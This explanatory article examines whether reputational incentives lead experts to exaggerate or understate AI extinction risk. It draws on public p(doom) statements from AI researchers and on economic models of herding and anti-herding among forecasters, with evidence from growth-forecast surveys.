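# Reputational incentives to exaggerate the risks of AI

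## What does it mean to exaggerate a risk that nobody can measure?

Reputational incentives are the rewards and penalties that people get from what others think of them. An expert who makes a public forecast can gain attention, clients, a promotion or a book contract, and can lose the respect of colleagues, whether or not the forecast turns out to be accurate. Economists have modelled for decades how these incentives affect what forecasters publish. Some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now say that the technology could cause human extinction, while others call the idea a fantasy. Reputational incentives could lead those who warn to sound more worried than they are, or less.

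The question of whether AI's risks are exaggerated became a public quarrel in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers hide their worry by choosing sensible-sounding words for the press, while he hears the same people express fear. An Anthropic employee made the same point in an internal chat, writing "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times report cited in Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*.

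Critics argue instead that people gain attention and money by sounding worried. Big Technology, a newsletter on the technology industry, lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups among the rewards for employees who speak out. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some AI enthusiasts go further and see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies.

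### Belief, statement and truth

Both sides of this dispute make claims about the gap between what people think about AI risk and what they say about it, so neither side needs to know how dangerous AI is. A person's private belief is what they would say about a risk if only accuracy were at stake. Their expressed belief is what they say where others can see it and attribute it to them. Exaggeration means expressing more concern than one privately holds, and understatement means expressing less. A researcher who would write "5 percent" in a locked diary exaggerates if she says 20 percent on television, and understates if she tells the interviewer that the whole matter is hypothetical.

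These definitions don't refer to the true risk, so a sincere person can be badly wrong without exaggerating. In *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*, the physician Prasad grants that the people who warn about AI believe what they say, but recalls confident medical predictions that failed. The geneticist Francis Collins, for example, promised that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose a patient's blood pressure pill. If Collins believed this, he made a bad forecast but did not exaggerate.

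Someone who exaggerates a risk can also be right about it. Suppose an engineer privately gives a dam a 5 percent chance of failing but tells the town council 50 percent so that it will act. A later inspection finds cracks that justify the higher figure. She still exaggerated, because she reported a higher risk than she believed, and her figure was right only by luck. So refuting a warning doesn't show that the person exaggerated, and proof that they did wouldn't change the size of the danger.

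What AI researchers say in private may also differ from what they believe. According to Hindustan Times, Coxon says he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately. But colleagues can reward pessimism in those discussions, just as newspaper readers can reward calm. What researchers tell each other is probably closer to their beliefs than what they tell reporters, but nobody has shown how much closer.

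Incentives may also affect what people believe. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of doom helps sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, because a technology that could end civilization seems able to handle office work. A warning can therefore work as advertising even when its author believes it. A writer in Prospect similarly charges that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it. If that is right, their private and stated beliefs agree, and both overstate the risk. Comparing what they say with what they think would not reveal the problem, which would lie in how they formed their views.

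### How a gap opens

The simplest case is a speaker who changes the number. A researcher who thinks 3 percent remembers that on the last panel nobody followed up on 3 percent, and this time he says 15. He could get a similar effect without touching the number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI might cause extinction, uses a standard identity from risk analysis:

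$$E[L] = P(E)\,E[L \mid E]$$

The expected loss from a bad event is the probability that it happens times the average loss if it does. A speaker can exaggerate either factor. Someone who privately believes there is a 10 percent chance of a severe disruption from which societies would recover, but tells an audience there is a 10 percent chance of "doom", has exaggerated the loss but not the probability.

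Public statements about a risk can be more alarmed than a group's private beliefs even when every speaker is candid, because worried members may speak more often than the rest. This is called a selection effect. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 percent or more. According to the Czech report SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the makers concede that the sample is unrepresentative. They approached people through their own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. A viewer who assumed the twelve were typical of the laboratories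 would overestimate the average worry there, though nobody in the videos had misreported anything. Selection can also make a group seem calmer than it is, when worried members keep quiet because their employers or colleagues disapprove of alarm.

The media add to the gap when they repeat the most extreme statement. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed Coxon in a post that put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. A few hours later Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he did not know his own probabilities for literal extinction, though he called the pace of development terrifying. Zeteo reproduced both posts a day later, showing 40.2 million views for Hubinger's and 506,000 for Wolfe's. The difference can't be attributed to the number alone, since Hubinger has a more prominent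 job and posted earlier. Still, anyone following the news that week was far more likely to see Hubinger's estimate than Wolfe's uncertainty, and Zeteo ran Wolfe's reply under a headline about nine experts who warn that AI could kill us all "very soon".

### Why p(doom) is hard to check

Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among rationalists, an online community devoted to careful reasoning, and spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4.

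Most forecasters have a record that others can check. If a meteorologist gives a 10 percent chance of rain on three hundred days, anyone can count whether it rained on about thirty of them. An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check the forecasts. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, someone who put the risk at 10 percent can fairly reply that they thought this outcome was 90 percent likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each estimate is a personal judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope.

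Big Technology concludes that the risk is completely unquantifiable and that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. That is a fair description of the evidence, but a p(doom) still reports how strongly a person believes something. People can misreport that belief, so they can exaggerate a risk even when nobody can measure it. However, their exaggeration can't be caught in the usual way, by comparing a forecaster's statements with what happened.

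Comparing one p(doom) with another is also unreliable, since "doom" covers different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's figure alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for human extinction, with no date attached, and the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave to things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is the highest of these and has the vaguest wording, which could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Scholars also confuse these events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, but Ord's figure, from his book *The Precipice*, was for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapses that people survive.

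Time spans differ just as much. Hubinger spoke of ten years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, asked about five, because three years would tie people to current systems and ten to fifteen would add uncertainty without making the answers much more useful. The time span greatly affects how large a risk sounds. If the yearly risk never changed, 10 percent over ten years would be about 5 percent over five years and 65 percent over a century.

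Listeners also drop conditions that speakers attach to their warnings. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* reports that Hubinger is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that arises when AI systems improve themselves, and that he described the risk from present models as minimal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "50/50 chance of doom", cited in Alexander (2026), *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, applies to the period shortly after AI reaches human level and does not include the chance that AI never gets there.

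Hinton's varying estimates of AI risk could easily pass for exaggeration. Alexander quotes him at 10 to 50 percent, Axios at 10 to 20 percent, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate. He may be adjusting the number to suit his audience, but he may equally have changed his mind or answered a different question each time. To show that someone exaggerates, we would need their private and public figures for the same event, over the same period and on the same assumptions, but for most of the famous numbers nobody has the private figure.

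Even when a speaker reports a risk estimate faithfully, it can sound more alarming to the audience than the speaker meant. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear it like a 10 percent chance that their plane will crash.

### The pull of the consensus

Speakers also adjust what they say to what their audience expects. The consensus is the view an audience expects from an informed person before hearing the speaker, and it differs between audiences. Herding means reporting a view closer to the consensus than one's private belief. Suppose a stock analyst's own work points to 9 percent profit growth at a company for which every rival forecasts 5, and she publishes 6. If growth comes in at 9, her clients will hardly blame her, because every other analyst was wrong too. If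 she had published 9 and growth came in at 5, she alone would have had to explain the mistake. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10 percent, talking to a newspaper whose readers expect experts to find the idea far-fetched, has the same reason to understate the figure, and this is roughly what Coxon alleges. In an office where most people are gravely worried, the same incentive would lead an unworried colleague to overstate the risk. Anti-herding means reporting a view further from the consensus than one's private belief, in either direction, because standing out is also rewarded.

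### Testimony and argument

If a speaker has an incentive to herd or to stand apart, readers have a reason to adjust how much they rely on the speaker's word, but not how they judge the speaker's reasoning. Hubinger's post contained both testimony and argument. The claim that the risk exceeds 10 percent is testimony, which a reader accepts because of who Hubinger is. The claim that no one at Anthropic yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence is a premise in an argument, and outsiders can test it against the company's published research, whatever Hubinger earns. Prasad's best objection to the doom scenarios can also be judged without regard to who makes it. He reasons that to kill everyone, a virus would have to be both deadlier and more contagious than natural ones and would have to escape the selection that favours milder variants, as it did with Omicron.

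Most people cannot check such arguments in detail, so they rely on testimony. A piece in Prospect complains that journalists did this in September 2026 with little questioning, assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. Anyone who relies on that assumption has reason to ask what the speaker stands to gain. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious because the laboratory pays her. The same question applies to people who offer reassurance. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, says that he is not worried about extinction, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars.

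## Why would an expert gain by standing apart from the consensus?

An expert gains by standing apart from the consensus when being right brings a larger reward if few others were right. Business journalism used to reward economists like this. Each year *Business Week* ran a write-up and photograph of the economist whose forecast for the past year had come closest. The publisher of Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter of professional forecasts, held a dinner for its winner. Laster, Bennett and Geoum note in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that reporters have strong reasons not to publicise the worst performers, since firms supply their forecasts for free and would have little reason to continue if they expected ridicule. A win could help a career. When the economist Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the board of the US Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his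 firm had twice produced the top Blue Chip forecast.

An economist who publishes the same forecast as everyone else is unlikely to stand out for being right, because everyone else will be right too. The reward for being right when few others were is called a contest incentive. Most experts also care about their accuracy reputation, which is a reputation for being well informed that depends on their own record, however their rivals do. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, model both rewards together and work out when forecasters move away from the consensus and when they stay close to it.

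### What a forecaster honestly believes

In the model, many forecasters try to predict a quantity *x*, such as next year's economic growth. Before doing private research, they all share the same expectation, µ, which is the consensus. They also agree on how uncertain *x* is, measured by the precision ν, which is one divided by the variance. A high ν means that public information already leaves little uncertainty about *x*. Each forecaster then sees a private signal *s* with precision τ, which equals *x* plus a random error. The signal stands for whatever the forecaster has that the public lacks, such as better data or a better way of reading the same data. Everyone publishes a forecast at the same moment, and *x* becomes known later.

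A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would publish the average of µ and *s*, weighted by their precisions:

$$E(x \mid s) = \frac{\nu\mu + \tau s}{\tau + \nu}$$

The weight on her own signal is τ/(τ+ν). This average is her private belief, and a forecast equal to it is honest.

If growth is measured as the distance from what everyone expects, so that µ = 0, and both precisions equal 1, the honest weight is 0.5. A forecaster whose research points to growth two points above expectations believes that it will be one point above. She discounts her own signal because some of the surprise is probably error.

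### Why the winners' share matters

In a contest, the forecaster who comes closest wins a prize, and forecasters who tie for first place share it. If there are very many forecasters, somebody lands on every possible value, so only those who are exactly right win anything. The expected payoff from publishing a forecast *f* is then proportional to a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{how likely it is that } x = f}{\text{how many rivals also publish } f \text{ when } x = f}$$

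An honest forecast maximizes the numerator of this ratio without regard to the denominator, and the number of rivals falls as *f* moves away from µ. Every rival gives some weight to the consensus, so their forecasts cluster towards zero even in years when growth is far from zero, and few of them get an unusual year right.

If all her rivals are honest, the forecaster who believes +1 can publish +1.1 instead and lower her chance of being exactly right by only about 1 percent, while the number of people who would share the prize falls by about 10 percent. At +1.2, her chance is down 4 percent and the number of co-winners is down 20 percent. Her chance barely falls at first because it follows a bell curve centred on her belief, and a bell curve is flat at its peak. Her rivals' forecasts are centred on zero, so at +1 their number is already falling quickly.

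Against honest rivals she should in fact go all the way to +2 and publish her raw signal. Her expected prize would be about 65 percent larger than if she were honest, even though she would be much less likely to win. Her rivals can do the same sums, however. Once they too put more weight on their signals, the unusual forecasts become more crowded and there is less to gain from going further out. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that the process settles at a weight of

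$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\nu\tau} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

on the private signal, which is always more than the honest weight. With both precisions at 1 the weight is 0.618, so the forecaster who believes +1 publishes +1.24. This is anti-herding, and nobody in the model has made a mistake or lost their temper. Each forecaster has given the best reply to what the others are doing.

The distortion depends on how much the public already knows. If the public knows nothing, forecasts don't cluster around µ, so no one gains by moving away from it and everyone reports honestly. The distortion is proportionally larger when the consensus is strong and private evidence is weak, so the forecasters with the least to add to the consensus overstate their own contribution the most. With ν = 4 and τ = 1, the honest weight on one's own signal is 0.2, but the contest weight is 0.39, almost double.

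Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that people reward the forecaster who came first because the public has limited attention, and it is easier to remember who won than how far off everyone was. A sensible observer would look only at the size of each forecaster's errors.

### Why a good reputation pulls the other way

A forecaster's wish to look accurate can distort her forecast, even though the honest forecast is the most accurate one on average. This happens because the audience wants to know how good her private information is, and has to infer what that information was from her forecast.

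Suppose the audience expects an expert to be honest. If she publishes a forecast of +1, the audience, knowing that honest forecasters halve their signals, will conclude that her signal was +2. The closer growth then comes to +2, the better informed she will look. But she expects growth of about +1, so she would rather have the audience think that her signal was +1. She therefore publishes +0.5, the honest forecast for a signal of +1.

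In this example, wanting a reputation for accuracy leads the forecaster to herd, though she isn't copying anyone and may not know what her rivals are publishing. She and her audience only need to share a consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that shading her forecast stops working once the audience understands the incentive and no longer expects honesty. No equilibrium then reveals her signal exactly. She can credibly say "higher than expected" or "lower than expected", but not by how much. With both precisions at 1, her listeners take "higher" to mean about +0.56, whether her signal was +0.3 or +3. These forecasts aren't shaded towards the consensus on average, but much of what the forecasters know never reaches the public.

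If the audience promised to score forecasters only by the distance between forecast and outcome, forecasters would do best to publish their honest forecasts. The distortion arises when the audience tries to judge them in a more sophisticated way, as employers and clients usually do when deciding whom to hire.

### Putting the two rewards together

Marinovic and colleagues give each forecaster a mixture of the two rewards. A number δ between 0 and 1 is the weight on accuracy reputation, 1 − δ is the weight on the contest, and θ = δ/(1 − δ) measures how strong accuracy reputation is relative to the contest. At θ = 0 only the contest matters. As long as θ is not too high, there is one equilibrium in which every forecaster follows the same straight-line rule:

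$$f = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sqrt{\tau(4\nu+\tau) - \dfrac{8\theta\nu^2}{\tau+\nu}} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

Here α is the weight that forecasters actually put on their own signals. It falls as θ rises, since a stronger concern for accuracy reputation keeps people nearer to µ. At θ = 0 the formula reduces to the contest weight *C*. The two rewards cancel exactly, and α equals the honest weight, when

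$$\theta = \frac{\tau\nu}{2(\tau+\nu)}$$

Forecasters anti-herd below this break-even value and herd above it. With both precisions at 1, the value is 0.25. Suppose one person has a signal of +2 and a private belief of +1, and another has a signal of −2 and a private belief of −1. The rule gives them the following forecasts.

| θ | Weight on own signal (α) | Forecast after a signal of +2 | Forecast after a signal of −2 | Compared with private belief |
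|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (contest only) | 0.618 | +1.24 | −1.24 | Further from the consensus |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | The same |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | +0.41 | −0.41 | Closer to the consensus |
| Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | Hardly any signal left |

At θ = 1 and above, no rule of this kind exists and forecasts become coarse again, as they do when only reputation counts.

In the model, forecasters are honest only if their profession happens to balance fame and respectability at exactly the right ratio, and nothing in the model pushes it there. An estimate from three decades of published growth forecasts puts growth forecasters on the contest side of that ratio, where fame counts for more.

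In this example, the two errors are not equally harmful. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.50, compared with 0.53 in the pure contest and 0.67 at θ = 0.75. The contest even improves the average of everybody's forecasts. If growth comes in two points above expectations, the signals average +2. Honest forecasters each halve their signal because it might be wrong, so their forecasts average only +1. That average is too cautious, because the random errors that justified each forecaster's caution mostly cancel out when the forecasts are averaged. Contestants discount their signals less and average +1.24, while forecasters at θ = 0.75 average +0.41.

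A reader who knew θ and the precisions could undo the distortion. She would see +1.24, divide by 0.618 to recover the signal of +2, and halve that to get the private belief of +1. In a profession with θ = 0.75, the same belief would appear as +0.41, which she could also correct. In practice she is unlikely to know θ, and without it she can't tell whether she is seeing a mild belief exaggerated to win a contest or a strong belief understated out of caution.

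### Why the contest has no favourite side

In every row of the table, the two forecasts average to zero, because the contest incentive moves the forecaster with a high signal up and the forecaster with a low signal down by the same distance. If the quantity were the danger of some technology, the same incentive would make worried experts sound more worried and unworried experts sound more dismissive. Their disagreement would widen, but the average forecast would not change. Marinovic and colleagues state that the average bias in the model is zero at every value of θ.

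This average covers all the cases that could arise. In any one case, the published forecasts can still fall on one side of what experts believe. In the example above, where growth came in at +2, the average private belief was +1 and the average published forecast in a contest was +1.24. The profession overstated its beliefs that year, though it still understated the truth. In another year, with growth two points below expectations, its published forecasts would have been gloomier than its private beliefs. When a question comes up only once, there is no other year to offset the gap, so the contest alone might produce a one-sided gap between belief and statement if most experts' evidence happened to fall on one side of the consensus.

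A bias that persists over many questions requires a separate reward for leaning one way. Marinovic and colleagues add one in an extension on partisan forecasting, changing the reputational part of the payoff so that the audience prefers forecasters whose information seems to have been somewhat more optimistic than the outcome. Every forecast then shifts in the same direction, whatever the forecaster's signal, and the shift grows with the size of the reward. If the shift were 0.3, the honest forecasts of +1 and −1 would become +1.3 and −0.7. The optimist would exaggerate, the pessimist would understate, and the average forecast would be 0.3 too high.

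The standard case of an incentive to favour one side is the stock analyst, whose employer may earn fees from the companies he covers and whose access to their managers may depend on staying friendly. His incentive to lean towards good news would exist however many rivals agreed with him. Someone who thinks that experts overstate a danger therefore has to show not only that experts want to stand out, but also that some audience rewards alarm more than equally unusual reassurance.

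### Different forecasts from identical beliefs

The mixed model assumes that forecasters have different private information, and the contest magnifies those existing differences. Laster and colleagues show that a reward for publicity can create disagreement even among forecasters who have the same information and agree on the probability of every outcome. In their model, forecasters also know what their colleagues are about to publish, which is nearly true in a profession whose members talk to each other constantly. An employer pays each forecaster for accuracy, with a penalty that rises with the square of the error, and adds a bonus for publicity. The publicity has a fixed value, which is shared among everyone who named the correct figure.

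Suppose a hundred forecasters all agree that growth will be 1 percent with probability 25 percent, 2 percent with probability 50 percent, and 3 percent with probability 25 percent. If only accuracy counted, all of them would publish 2. Now suppose only publicity counted, and those whose forecasts proved correct shared it equally. If everyone published 2, each would have a 50 percent chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity, while anyone who switched to 1 or 3 would have a 25 percent chance of getting all of it. Forecasters would keep switching until 25 published 1, 50 published 2 and 25 published 3, when nobody could gain by switching. The spread of forecasts would then match the spread of probabilities, even though all the forecasters agree on those probabilities. If accuracy and publicity both count, the result lies in between. For example, if the expected penalty for publishing 1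 or 3 equals the publicity that someone at 2 can expect, about 67 forecasters will publish 2 and about 17 will publish each of the others.

To an outsider, the profession would seem to disagree about the economy. The forecaster who says 3 percent would have to defend that figure on television, presumably with conviction, and viewers could not tell that he privately expects 2 percent.

In the model by Laster and colleagues, employers also differ in how much they reward publicity and accuracy. Forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity make the most extreme forecasts, while those whose pay depends on accuracy stay near the consensus. An independent consultant who has to attract clients should therefore stray further from the consensus than an economist at a manufacturer that uses the forecasts to plan production.

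As in the mixed model, the distortions cancel out and the average forecast is unbiased if the probabilities are symmetric around the expected value. The probabilities of a rare disaster aren't symmetric, because the loss is probably nothing but could be enormous. When accuracy and publicity both count, fewer people make forecasts far out in the long tail than the probabilities alone would suggest, because the penalty rises steeply with the size of the error. For such a risk, the model would make the average published forecast a little too low. One would expect the opposite from a profession that seeks publicity, but the result depends on employers penalising large errors.

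### Being the only clever one

In the models so far, all experts speak at once. In practice they often speak in turn, and the second has to decide whether to agree with the first. A well-known model by Scharfstein and Stein (1990) gives a reason to agree. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of this literature, explains the model. Some experts are able and others are not, and neither they nor the audience know which are which. Able experts all see the same signal, while the others see noise. The second expert therefore knows that if he contradicts the first, the audience will suspect that at least one of them is not able. If he agrees and both turn out to be wrong, they share the blame, since even able experts can receive a misleading signal. So he may ignore his own information and repeat what the first expert said.

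Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, keep most of this setup but assume that an expert is most valuable when he is the only able one. He can then charge more, because the client has no other able adviser to make him compete with. If being the only able expert is valuable enough, the second expert always opposes the first, whatever his own information, so a listener learns nothing from his opposition. If it is less valuable, he may herd instead.

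In *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games*, Yoon (2007) ties rewards directly to being right rather than to guesses about who is able. Two people with equally reliable signals predict in turn which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Each gains 1 if both are right and loses 1 if both are wrong. Someone who is right alone gains more than 1, and someone who is wrong alone loses more than 1. The first person always reports her signal truthfully, and Yoon examines what the second will do.

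Suppose two experts predict in turn whether there will be a boom or a slump. Being right alone pays 11, being wrong alone costs 2, and each expert's private signal is correct 60 percent of the time. The first expert predicts a boom, and the second expert's signal also points to a boom. Since the two signals agree, he should put the probability of a boom at about 69 percent. He can expect to gain about 0.4 if he agrees with her, but about 2 if he predicts a slump, because he has a 31 percent chance of being the only one right and gaining 11. So he predicts a slump even though he thinks it unlikely. With these payoffs, he will do this whenever signals are correct less than two-thirds of the time. When signals are more reliable than that, the chance of being right alone is too small, and he reports what his signal shows.

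When the penalty for being wrong alone exceeds the reward for being right alone, the follower always agrees with the leader, even if his own signal points the other way. Yoon concludes that people with little reputation to lose, or with a hard task at which failure is forgivable, should tend to oppose the leader, while people who have a good name, or whose task looks easy, should follow. This predicts more opposition on a question as hard as the future of a new technology than on questions experts usually get right.

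### When a bold view looks like knowledge

In all the models above, the outcome eventually becomes known, so there is some penalty for being wrong. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager whose audience has to judge him before anyone knows how his decisions turned out. Each year he sees a new private signal of how profitable a project is and decides how much to invest in it. As Valsecchi describes the set-up, the manager knows whether his signals are precise or vague, but the audience sees only how much he invests.

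A manager with precise signals should respond to them strongly. Suppose everyone initially expects a project to be average. If a good manager puts a weight of 0.8 on his signal and a poor one puts 0.2, a signal of +2 leads them to estimates of +1.6 and +0.4. Good managers therefore make unusual investments more often than poor ones, so observers take an unusual investment as a sign of skill. This gives every manager a reason to invest as if he were surer than he is, though his concern for the project's profits limits how far he exaggerates.

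Later, the same wish to look able makes the manager too conservative instead. The project's true profitability doesn't change, so a manager whose early signals were precise should have little to revise. A large change of course would suggest that his first decisions rested on poor information, so he sticks to his earlier position even when new evidence should move him. An expert who makes his name with an extreme view could face the same problem. Having exaggerated at the start to look confident, he would lose face by returning to what he believes.

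Confidence can signal expertise even when people check the outcome, provided that forecasters know how good they are. Marinovic and colleagues discuss a version of their model in which each forecaster knows how precise her own information is. More precise forecasters hold more extreme beliefs, so extreme forecasts look expert, and the desire to seem accurate pushes forecasters away from the consensus as well as towards it. The push away from the consensus is stronger when the public has a firm idea of the answer, because a forecaster who contradicts it must seem very sure of herself. When the public has only a vague idea, forecasters gain little by being far from its estimate, and the pull towards the consensus is stronger.

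Ottaviani and Sørensen qualify the earlier result that wanting a reputation for accuracy leads experts to herd. They argue that people who don't know how able they are will herd, while people who know it well enough will exaggerate. They take this to mean that young professionals should be cautious and older ones bold, the reverse of the pattern in Prendergast and Stole's title. The two predictions rest on different assumptions about what experts know of themselves and what their audience can observe, so neither necessarily applies to a new profession.

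People who receive advice can also try to look knowledgeable by rejecting it. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) analyses decision makers who care about their reputations, such as a minister with a panel of advisers. Anyone can follow the panel's advice, but a minister who overrules it appears to know something her advisers don't. She therefore contradicts both them and the prevailing view more often than her information warrants. Some ministers won't consult anyone, even when advice is free, because deciding alone makes them look better.

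In the model, even advisers who care only about a good outcome misreport what they know, because they expect the minister to overreact against their advice. A safety engineer with no reputation of her own at stake might likewise word a firm warning as a mild concern, for fear that the decision maker would reject a firm one to show independence. *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy 2000) derives similar results without assuming a tournament or any competition between the minister and her advisers for pay or a future job. So a single decision maker who wants to impress an audience can produce anti-herding, even without a prize that only one person can win.

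Reputation also may not make people cautious in the way Yoon suggests. In the model of *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of how managers imitate one another, decision makers with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because their reputation gives them confidence in their own information and protects them if things go badly. Both arguments are plausible, since a celebrated scientist has more to lose from a wrong prediction than a student does but can also survive one more easily. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether he is contradicting the people who gave him his reputation.

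Enjoying disagreement doesn't guarantee that people will disagree. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) examines people who act one after another and learn from those before them. Suppose experts in some field are known to enjoy contradicting each other, but the second expert agrees with the first. The third will infer that the second had strong evidence for agreeing. She may then follow them both against her own information, even though she would have trusted her own judgement if her colleagues were known to agree readily.

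## Do forecasters in other fields exaggerate?

Economic forecasters in the United States appear to publish forecasts further from the consensus than their evidence warrants, and those who gain most from publicity stray furthest. Laster and colleagues, whose model predicts this, tested it on twenty years of the Blue Chip newsletter. They collected 1,197 forecasts of next year's growth by 129 firms from the December issues, and sorted the firms by type with the help of the newsletter's editor. They then measured how far each forecast lay, in either direction, from the average of the published forecasts, which they used as the consensus.

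| Type of firm | Average distance from the consensus (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Econometric modellers | 0.43 |
| Other (trade associations, insurers, government agencies) | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |

This is roughly the order that the model predicts. The type of firm explained about 10 percent of the variation in distance, but less than 1 percent when Laster and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs. Independent forecasters strayed in both directions, as expected if they are rewarded for being unusual and right.

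Departing from the consensus made their forecasts less accurate. Among the 38 firms with long enough records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four firms beat it in the first ten years and ten beat it in the next nine, but no firm did so in both. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have done well to copy the average from the previous month's newsletter. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), whose work Laster and colleagues discuss, found something similar in forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills. For every tenth of a percentage point by which a forecast exceeded the previous month's consensus, it tended to be too high by a further 0.056 to 0.079 points, so more than half of a typical departure from the consensus was error.

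Ehrbeck and Waldmann suspected overconfidence, while Laster and colleagues think that forecasters stray from the consensus on purpose. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. People with unusual opinions may also be the ones who leave a bank to set up on their own, in which case the independents would stray even if they reported their real views. Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card file that journalists used to keep on their desks. A journalist who wants a range of views will call the economist who always expects a slump, and the economist benefits from the call whether or not a slump comes. Such a forecaster should lean the same way every year, but Laster and colleagues did not test whether the independents did.

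### How much weight forecasters give their own evidence

Marinovic and colleagues tried to measure directly the gap between what forecasters published and what they believed, using 1,318 growth forecasts from *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004. They looked at how much growth varied from year to year, how much the forecasts varied, and how closely the two moved together. From these three quantities, they used a model to estimate how good the forecasters' private information was and how much weight the forecasters put on it.

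The forecasters' private information was poor. An honest forecaster would have given it a weight of 0.13, with the rest going to the consensus, but the forecasters gave it 0.27. If a forecaster's own research pointed to growth four points above the consensus, her honest forecast would have been about half a point above it, but she would have published one about 1.1 points above it. With information of this quality, a pure contest would produce a weight of about 0.32. The forecasters' weight was therefore about 70 percent of the way from the honest weight to the pure-contest weight, and Marinovic and colleagues could not statistically rule out that the forecasters cared only about the contest.

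Forecast errors give a simpler sign of the same thing. An honest forecaster has already allowed for her likely mistakes, so her forecast shouldn't help predict her error. In the *Business Week* data, higher forecasts tended to overshoot more, with a correlation of 0.41 between forecast and error.

The estimate is less certain than 1,318 forecasts might suggest, because they cover only 33 years. The calculation treats the observations as independent, but everyone forecasting the same year faced the same surprises. Marinovic and colleagues also give two other possible explanations for the same numbers. The model assumes that forecasters share one view of how the economy works, but they may start from different views. An economist whose theory always leads him to expect a boom will honestly publish forecasts far from the consensus. Forecasters may also overrate their own research and honestly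 give it twice the weight it deserves. In both cases, forecasters would be mistaken but would publish what they believed.

The forecasts were also too low on average, at 2.7 percent against actual growth of 3.2 percent. The contest can't explain this, because it favours neither high nor low forecasts. Some of the gap may arise because Marinovic and colleagues compared the forecasts with the latest revised growth figures, which the forecasters could not have known. Whatever its cause, the gap between forecasts and outcomes doesn't show whether the forecasters published gloomier forecasts than they privately believed.

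### The anonymity puzzle

One way to separate belief from strategy is to compare named and anonymous forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies participants only by code number. Croushore (1993) explained that this should let an economist make an extreme forecast she believes in, such as 5 percent growth, without feeling pressure to conform. He was concerned with herding. If named forecasters are instead competing to stand out, anonymity should bring forecasts closer together, because an unusual forecast can't build an anonymous forecaster's public reputation.

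Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more dispersed in the anonymous survey than in the *Business Week* survey. Croushore would expect this if names made people cautious, but it is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that the named forecasters were anti-herding. Perhaps people who can't be blamed take less care, which would also widen the spread. The two surveys didn't have the same participants, and Marinovic and colleagues say that the comparison needs more careful work.

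The anonymous forecasts may also be the public ones with the names removed. People in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the figure they have already prepared for publication. Preparing a second figure is extra work, and a forecaster might worry that the survey's editor would notice the difference. If that is the usual practice, comparing the two sets of forecasts can't show what forecasters privately think.

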